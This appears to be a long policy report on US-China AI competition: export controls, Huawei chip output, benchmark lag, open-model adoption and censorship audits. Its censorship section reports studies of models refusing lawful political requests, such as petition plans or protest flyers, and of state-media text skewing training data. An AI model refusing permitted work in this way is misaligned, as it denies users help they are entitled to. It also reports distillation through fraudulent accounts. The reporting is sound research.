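China publishes the strongest open-weight models, so this fallback depends partly on Chinese and American policy. In July 2026, the technology industry publicly protested twice after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on 22 July on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It accepted stricter security requirements for government systems and critical infrastructure that use a model under a foreign adversary's control. But it argued that those requirements should not apply to an American company running published weights on its own servers unless a foreign party could still control the model, access it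 remotely or see its data.

Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and other companies published a joint statement. They argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders could not inspect. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, since free Chinese models compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run them.

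An American restriction could also affect other countries. Washington might require them to ban Chinese models before they can buy advanced chips, much as the Emirati company G42 had to remove Huawei equipment. A country that planned to fall back on Chinese models if it lost access to American ones would then need American permission for those too. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, and the hardware to run them, rather than rely on downloading a model when they need it.

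The United States has struggled before to control technology that people can copy. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. PGP, a free encryption program, spread abroad over the internet anyway. Campaigners also published its source code as a book, which people outside the country scanned into computers. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions, though the Commerce Department still controls some encryption tools. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

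The comparison with encryption is convincing for open weights that are already public. Hackers could ignore an American ban on Chinese models, while law-abiding hospitals and banks would lose a tool for defending themselves. The comparison is much less convincing for closed models such as Fable, whose users never had a copy to pass on. Another difference is that encryption ran on any home computer, whereas K3 needs dozens of expensive chips, which governments can control more easily than files.

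China could also end the supply of new open models by refusing the export licences that it would grant automatically under its current draft rules. Compliance Week notes that China has had a system for approving AI releases since 2023 and could extend it to model weights with few additions.

If both governments tightened their rules, other countries would still have the weights they had saved, and a few developers elsewhere, such as Mistral and the Swiss team behind Apertus, might keep publishing new ones. A government that already runs a model from one of these developers alongside a Chinese one would have staff who know how to switch.

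## Whether chip controls preserve a lead

Chips are easier to withhold than published model weights, which no government can recall. The United States has kept the best chips from China since October 2022. Supporters of the controls predict that the shortage will hold Chinese developers back. Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicts that it will make China build its own chip industry sooner, in which case the United States would lose a customer and its leverage.

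| | If controls mainly hold China back | If controls mainly speed up self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Chip output | Grows slowly, limited by tools and memory China cannot buy | Grows faster than it would have, with fewer and fewer foreign parts |
| Total compute | China's share of the world total stays small or falls | The share falls at first, then recovers |
| Model quality | The lag grows once foreign help ends | The lag shrinks even without foreign help |

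The two predictions look much the same for the first few years, because China has lost its foreign supply and has not yet replaced it. They differ on how long that period lasts.

### Making advanced chips with older machines

A chip plant prints each layer of a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses deep ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is about fourteen times as long. A single exposure cannot print the finest lines close enough together, so SMIC splits each such layer's pattern into two or more coarser patterns and prints them in turn, each in the gaps left by the last. Every pass adds etching steps and must align with the previous one to within a few nanometres, so wafers take longer to finish and pick up more defects. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that Huawei's Ascend AI chips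 take about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC.

Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last through 2030 because TSMC is improving too.

Defects also make large chips disproportionately expensive. They occur more or less at random across a wafer, so a bigger die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI uses the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. The largest die a machine can print is close to 800 square millimetres. If 70 percent of the phone processors worked, only 12 percent of dies that size would. The large die has about six times the area, but SMIC would have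 to process about 33 times as much silicon for each one that worked.

Huawei has adapted by using smaller dies. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while this year's Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density used in the example, the yield would rise from 18 to 35 percent. Each new chip has only about two thirds of the old one's computing power, but the same wafers would produce more than three times as many working chips, doubling the total compute. One would expect this kind of engineering improvement if scarcity speeds up self-sufficiency.

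### The memory shortage

Processor dies are no longer the scarcest part of Huawei's Ascend chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production. Goujon and colleagues calculate that China could make the processor dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 even with poor yields. If half the dies worked and Huawei got half of the country's 7-nanometre capacity, the figure would exceed 6 million.

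Those processors also need high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers make it by grinding memory dies down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, stacking eight or more and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 97 percent chance of success, 78 percent of eight-layer stacks and 69 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work.

SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce 2 million memory stacks in 2026, according to The Decoder. That is enough for about 250,000 910C chips, which need eight stacks each. Using its own model, Epoch AI similarly estimated that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, would supply memory for about 240,000 Ascend 950s this year.

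Huawei gets around part of the shortage by making two versions of the 950. One appears to use a slower kind of memory that CXMT can already make in quantity, and it reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the other version. The slower speed is tolerable in the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, but it is a serious handicap in the second, when the chip must reread the model's weights for each new piece of the answer. Huawei therefore saves its high-bandwidth memory for the other version.

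Chinese memory production should grow quickly, but Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch AI separates the two effects by comparing Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
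| Total compute (the product of the two) | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

Epoch AI also tried a much more optimistic assumption for 2030, in which China devotes eighteen times as many wafers to this memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### From wafers to H100-equivalents

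The analyst makes these estimates by multiplying a series of figures. A standard wafer has room for about 140 whole dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35 percent yield, 49 work, enough for 24 Ascend 950s. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100 and the wafer produces about 12 H100-equivalents. The analyst then does the same calculation for memory and uses the smaller result.

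Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 starts from the memory because that is the tighter limit. It adds up four supplies:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950, slower version | Chinese, probably ordinary low-power memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950, faster version | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950, faster version | Smuggled | 80,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |

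Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s, at 0.505 H100-equivalents each, come to 540,000. Its 430,000 910Cs, at about 0.79 each, add 340,000, for a total of about 880,000 H100-equivalents from 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips this year, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

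JP Morgan earlier expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese plants in 2026, according to 3DTested, enough for a little over 400,000 two-die chips. Cambricon, a Chinese competitor, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips, Tom's Hardware reported. If Cambricon met its target and every chip matched an H100, which is a generous assumption, the two companies together would make only 6 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Forecasts for the year differ by a factor of three or four, but the gap with Nvidia is more than tenfold.

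Specifications can overstate a chip's performance. Those of Huawei's 910C imply 79 percent of the performance of an Nvidia H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it achieved about 60 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth per dollar, where the faster 950 matches Nvidia's B300 if it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. For a company that mainly serves chatbots, this may matter more than peak computing power.

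### Signs that China is speeding up

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the maximum that the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler had given Congress that June. But that total overstates progress toward self-sufficiency. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so much of the output relied on foreign parts that Huawei had bought before controls took effect or obtained despite them.

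The market for chipmaking tools offers better evidence of acceleration. Goujon and colleagues found that the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China shrank 3 percent a year over the seven quarters from mid-2024, while the top five local firms' sales grew 36 percent a year. YMTC, which makes storage chips, lost access to American tools in 2022. It has since reportedly filled more than half of its production lines with Chinese equipment and won 13 percent of the world market for its type of chip. But storage chips depend much less on advanced lithography than AI processors do, so SMIC cannot simply follow YMTC's example.

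Huawei's most ambitious answer to the lithography problem is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another. American export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei is using the technique in a phone chip this year and plans the first Ascend chip to use it for 2030. Nvidia expects to stack circuits in 2028, using a process that is already far denser than Huawei's. Huawei's plan could still succeed in the 2030s if stacking proves easier to improve than lithography.

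### Stockpiles, smuggling, rentals and distillation

Chinese companies have had more compute than their own factories could provide. They bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, just before the United States restricted it. At eight stacks per chip, that was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, before assembly losses. Huawei also got about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through an intermediary. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out this year, so earlier production figures are a poor guide to later ones.

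Smuggling adds finished chips as well as parts. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, three quarters of what Huawei will make this year. The estimate for smuggled memory is much less certain, because Epoch AI infers the amount from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. But smuggling could not easily grow enough to close the gap with Nvidia. Even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion in 2028 to smuggle ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied it with, it would make only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

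Rented compute is harder to count because leases are private. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion on overseas AI infrastructure that year, which ByteDance called incorrect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an index in which the price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, when the new American rule on remote access took effect. Asian data centres also began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Prices move for many reasons, but the price drop and the search for new clients both fit the view that Chinese companies were renting a lot of compute.

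Moonshot's expectations are the most direct evidence of how much renting overseas compute helps. People familiar with the matter said that the company normally leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. This forecast comes from unnamed insiders, though, and the company could respond by training smaller models more often.

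Chinese developers can also save compute by distilling American models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Even this small amount is valuable because the answers show a model how to work through difficult tasks after it has learned the basics from ordinary text. A developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work.

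American developers have become better at blocking this. According to The Business Times, stronger safeguards are part of the reason Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new limits on compute could delay it into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes these two pressures. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 in November, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If outside tests confirm that, the chip shortage will have led to a real gain in efficiency, although American developers can use the same methods on far more chips.

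### How many months behind

Most estimates express the gap between American and Chinese models as the time since the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. Epoch AI calculates this from an index that combines many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses a similar method with its own choice of tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated the lag of open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, according to The Decoder. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) worked out its lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

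| Period | Models | Lag in months | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Early 2025 | Best open models | 6 to 10 | UK AI Security Institute |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | CAISI |
| By July 2026 | Best open models | 4 to 7 | UK AI Security Institute |
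| July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 | scaling01 |

CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task by finding the values that best fit all the results. It models the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's reporting scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference makes GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task more than 12 times DeepSeek V4's, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

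The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI picked its tests before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on a private test of moving software between programming languages. DeepSeek's benchmark results suggest a shorter lag than its own technical paper, which estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

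Kimi K3 still trails American models on some difficult tests, although some observers concluded that it had closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models at building web pages, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the index on which K3 did best. On a set of very hard math problems, K3 was behind an American model from seven months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, but remained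 well behind the leading American models.

Chinese developers seem to have gained ground in the first half of 2026. CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. K3 reduced the lag on the same index to about five months.

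Evidence since July is thinner. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the smallest on record. However, a percentage gap on a benchmark can't be converted into months, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests the lag may grow again.

### Why the gap does not measure the controls

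Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first broad controls, so it has no baseline from before them. A steady seven-month lag could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they kept China from catching up.

The controls were also weaker in practice than on paper. Nvidia legally sold China the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 after that, and Chinese companies could rent the best chips abroad until last month. Chips bought in 2023 still work. The models of early 2026 therefore show what Chinese developers could do with restricted access to American hardware, rather than with no access.

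The lag also depends on things other than chip controls. A follower can shorten it by reading the leader's papers, avoiding its failed experiments and distilling its models. American developers sometimes hold models back for safety testing or because of government concerns, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. American companies also spend far more, so they might have led by several months without any controls.

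The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months behind handles tasks less than a third as long as the leader's. If the doubling time were seven months, it would handle tasks half as long. The lag also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each country can run, so a Chinese laboratory could match the best American model and still have to ration access to its own.

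### Lost sales and rare earths

Nvidia made $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, about 13 percent of its revenue. When the US government stopped sales of the H20 that April, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion. Jensen Huang has since said that in China "we have now dropped to zero". Tom's Hardware, which reported the remark, also reported that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year. Nvidia has softened the loss by selling elsewhere, because demand exceeds what TSMC and the memory makers can supply. The longer-lasting effect may be that Huawei now has more money for its next designs.

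China can also retaliate through rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in powerful magnets and in some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop work. The United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China in late May, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal to resume magnet exports.

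The second round had more to do with export controls. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. It said it would review licence applications involving advanced chips case by case. China had in effect copied the American method of regulating goods made abroad. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, and on 30 October he and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. China suspended its October rules for the same period but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

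The chip controls account for only part of this cost, since the first round was a response to tariffs. But the episode showed that China could make the United States give up new controls within weeks. Goujon and colleagues warn that if Congress passes the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking tools, China could withhold tungsten, molybdenum or magnets that toolmakers need. New mines and refineries take years to build, so for now the United States risks a shortage elsewhere in the supply chain each time it tightens the controls.

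### What would separate the two predictions

The evidence suggests that controls hold China back in chips and total compute, at least until 2030. The main limits on Huawei's output are advanced lithography and high-bandwidth memory, both of which the United States and its allies restrict. Even under very optimistic assumptions, Huawei remains far behind. China is becoming more self-sufficient, probably faster than it would have without controls, but it is starting from a low base and its competitor keeps improving.

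The evidence that chip controls preserve a lead is much weaker for models. Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the frontier despite the controls, and nobody can say with confidence how close they would be without them. Moonshot's own planning is the clearest sign that compute matters.

Huawei's output in 2028 will be one test of how fast China is replacing its foreign supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents that year if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei produced several million, and teardowns found no foreign parts, China would be replacing that supply much faster than expected.

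Chinese developers' lag on private benchmarks in late 2027 will be another test of whether chip controls preserve a lead, provided the remote-access rule actually cuts those developers off from foreign compute. A lag of a year or more would suggest that foreign compute had been keeping them close. If the lag stayed near five months while they trained on Chinese chips, the case for denying them compute would be much weaker. Safeguards against distillation tightened at about the same time as the remote-access rule, so either could explain a wider gap. Comparing companies would help separate the two. If the loss of rented chips caused the gap, a developer that already owned enough chips inside China should slow down much less than one that had rented them in Malaysia. That difference should be smaller if the cause was losing access to American models' answers.

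## Whether worldwide use gives a state influence

US advocates of AI exports and Chinese government planners both expect their country to gain influence when foreigners use its AI. "Influence" can mean several things, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Kind of influence | How it would work | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Foreign customers help pay for the next model or chip | Income from abroad that developers spend on research |
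| Standards and habits | Foreign developers learn one country's tools, and regulators write rules around them | Developers who stay when a better product appears |
| Content | Models shape what foreign users read | Answers that follow the home state's line, and readers who change their views |
| Concessions | A foreign government gives way because it fears losing access | A government that reverses a decision after a threat |

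A country can have one kind of influence without the others. For example, a free Chinese model might spread Beijing's view of Taiwan to millions of readers without earning its developer any money.

### How far American and Chinese AI reach

American companies have the most users of finished products. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land (October 2026). Most people use these apps for free. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid for it. In November 2025, OpenAI began giving people in India, ChatGPT's second-largest market, a free year of its cheapest paid plan.

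Cloud services bring in money more reliably. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in mid-2025, and about 70 percent in Europe, according to Synergy Research Group. Goujon and colleagues conclude that Chinese providers play almost no part in the competition for AI cloud customers outside China.

China leads in open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models had 723 million, and European models had 163 million. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese developers' share of open-model use rose from under 3 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months.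 That share excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT.

Chinese chatbots do best where American companies are absent. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. It also estimated that Africans used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions, so restrictions on American services are not the only reason for its popularity.

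### What a download counts

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. A software company whose automated tests fetch a small model 200 times a day adds 6,000 downloads a month without adding any users, while a bank that copies a large model once and runs it for 50,000 employees adds only one download.

Download counts favour developers of small models. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. DeepSeek has far fewer downloads than Qwen but leads among the largest models. It accounted for up to three quarters of the open-model use that Lambert and Brand could see on OpenRouter in mid-2025.

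Download totals also depend on who counts them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's so far that year. Alibaba's total averages about 500 million a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. Some of the difference must be growth, but Lambert and Brand also left out many specialised models and filtered suspicious spikes from their older data.

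Estimates of national shares vary even more. The Decoder cites a Stanford analysis that put China's share of downloads at 17.1 percent and the United States' at 15.8 percent in the year to August 2025, while Goujon and colleagues put them at 41 and 31 percent for all of 2025. The analysts probably treated unaffiliated developers differently. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals or groups with no clear home country.

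China leads in open models by all these counts, but they provide little evidence of how many people read a Chinese model's answers, and almost none about revenue.

### What it costs to leave

Most model providers accept requests in nearly the same format, so a programmer can often change models by editing an address and a name. The programmer's company then has to test the new model and rewrite some instructions. Goujon and colleagues report that Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its internal AI spending while its AI use grew, partly by sending its engineers' requests to Chinese open models by default. Coinbase could switch those requests to other models at short notice.

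Developers switch models quickly, according to OpenRouter's figures. Meta's models had 37 percent of open-model use there in January 2025 but had dropped out of the top ten by August. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released a model in December 2025 and had 27 percent a month later.

Developers who adapt a model have more to redo when they switch, but they switch too, and two companies have already lost the lead that Alibaba now holds. Mistral's models were the base for 57 percent of new adaptations on Hugging Face in December 2023. Meta's led with 44 percent in August 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen models had 69 percent by February 2026. Some developers are slower to switch, and Meta and Google each kept about a tenth of new adaptations despite releasing few models.

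Britain's competition regulator found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switched providers each year. Switching requires them to move their data, often for a fee, and rebuild software around another company's databases and security settings. An EU law bans switching fees from January 2027, but customers will still have to retrain their engineers.

To leave Nvidia, a company with 10,000 of its chips, bought at $30,000 each, would have to replace $300 million of equipment and any code written for Nvidia's CUDA software. The largest developers can afford this. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and employs engineers who can adapt its code to each. A university laboratory usually uses whatever chips its existing code supports. Small customers therefore find it harder than large ones to leave CUDA. The alternatives that Anthropic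 uses also come from American companies.

### A regional model that keeps changing its base

AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. TechNode (2025) reported in November that the programme had switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba had trained the new base model on 36 trillion tokens. For SEA-LION, Alibaba then trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, about 0.3 percent as much. AI Singapore supplied regional data and tested the result.

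AI Singapore had not used Meta's models exclusively before the change, so it was less of a Chinese victory over an American supplier than it looked. AI Singapore had already built a version of SEA-LION on Google's Gemma 2. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, an AI Singapore manager explained that Gemma 2's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, suited the region's languages better. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus.

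AI Singapore owns the parts that are hardest to replace: its regional data, its tests and its staff's experience. It can try them on each new base model. Alibaba gained publicity and a working relationship with a respected public institution. It may also have gained some loyalty. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a later AI Singapore release that was built on a newer Qwen model and kept Qwen's tokenizer, though the engineers may simply have thought Qwen was still the best choice.

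### What models refuse to discuss

Chinese law requires AI services for the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 standard, a developer must show that its model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. According to CEIAS, a Central European think tank, developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. These rules apply inside China, but if a developer trains one model for all its customers, users abroad may get the same refusals.

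Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the American models at most 2.8 percent. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. The gap was smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it.

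A cautious model might refuse political requests regardless of the country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the place names and the word for the government in each request. The requests were in English and concerned lawful, peaceful activities such as organising a petition.

| Where the request was set | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
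|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for a Chinese city it declined and recommended official channels. The Chinese models also refused many requests to organise support for the government, which fits earlier research showing that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. A Brazilian using Kimi to plan a campaign at home would be refused much less often than a Chinese exile would.

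American models, too, refused more often when a request concerned China. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, reports a similar pattern in ten models, nine of them American. The Board sent the models identical requests from Australia for material criticising leaders. They refused 34 percent of requests about five countries that punish such criticism and 14 percent of requests about five that do not. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled every request for one about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

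China also influences American models through the text they learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found 3.1 million documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media in one public training dataset. After they trained a Meta model further on 6,400 such documents, its answers were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. When they asked commercial American models the same questions in Chinese and English, human judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable to Beijing in 75 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language were more flattering to the government where the press was less free.

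Those audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the older ones did. A government that controls most of what people publish in its language can therefore shape the output of foreign models without exporting any AI.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found propaganda in one of DeepSeek-R1's 1,200 English answers, compared with two of 1,200 from an OpenAI model. Propaganda was more common in Chinese answers. The topic also matters. According to CEPA, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek concealed important information when asked about Estonian security.

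American models also have political leanings. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 public figures. These leanings differed between models from different world regions, but American models differed from one another too, on progressive values. That variety makes it harder for Washington to use them to spread a single message. None of these audits measured whether slanted answers changed readers' minds, which they would have to do for a government to benefit.

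### Whether the restrictions survive retraining

A developer can build a restriction into a model's weights or into the service around the model, but only a restriction in the weights is carried over to every copy. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but answers from the version Amazon hosts did not. On sensitive American topics, neither version's answers differed markedly from the group's.

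That suggests that much of the censorship was in DeepSeek's own service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises other research, which found that some of R1's censorship passed into models trained on its answers, so at least part of it was in R1's weights.

Local training removes some of the influence that remains. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, put 300 questions from a Chinese test of political compliance to 25 models. Chinese models refused or hedged 40.7 percent of the time and Meta's Llama models 5.8 percent. Four models that Japanese companies had built on Qwen averaged 11.7 percent. Two of them never refused or hedged, one did so 11 percent of the time and the other 35.7 percent. One of the four called Taiwan an inseparable part of China.

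The companies had trained all four models further on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why only two had lost the restrictions. Ito and Takaguchi counted set phrases such as "I cannot answer", so they would have missed subtler evasions. They also found that a Japanese government programme had registered some models built on Chinese ones as "domestic base models". Officials who rely on that label might not think to test them for Chinese censorship.

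Developers who try to remove the censorship can get better results. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts on topics China censors. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more recent test by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions. The new model did not inherit the censorship. However, CTGT was training it for financial reasoning, so the data may have contained little political material to copy.

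Exported restrictions are therefore most likely to reach people who use a Chinese company's own app or a local model whose developer never checked for them. A company with competent engineers can remove much of the slant, but a small government without the staff or test questions in its own language is more exposed.

### What Huawei's networks brought China

Western officials once predicted that Huawei's 5G equipment would give China influence over the countries that bought it. Many countries did buy it, and Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei and its smaller rival ZTE have supplied roughly half of the 5G radio equipment sold outside China and the G7 since 2018.

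The sales brought revenue and influence over technical standards. Huawei owns many patents that every 5G phone uses, so it collects royalties even in countries that ban its equipment. But it earned only $560 million from licences in 2022, about 0.6 percent of its revenue. Goujon and colleagues also see countries moving towards China's rules on radio frequencies. In 2025 Brazil, India and EU countries signalled that they would reserve the upper part of the 6-gigahertz band for mobile networks, as China does, while the United States gives the whole band to Wi-Fi.

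However, India has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, and European mobile operators wanted the extra frequencies for themselves. A country can adopt a Chinese standard because it suits local companies, without depending on Chinese suppliers. Britain, by contrast, bought Huawei's equipment for years and then ordered its removal.

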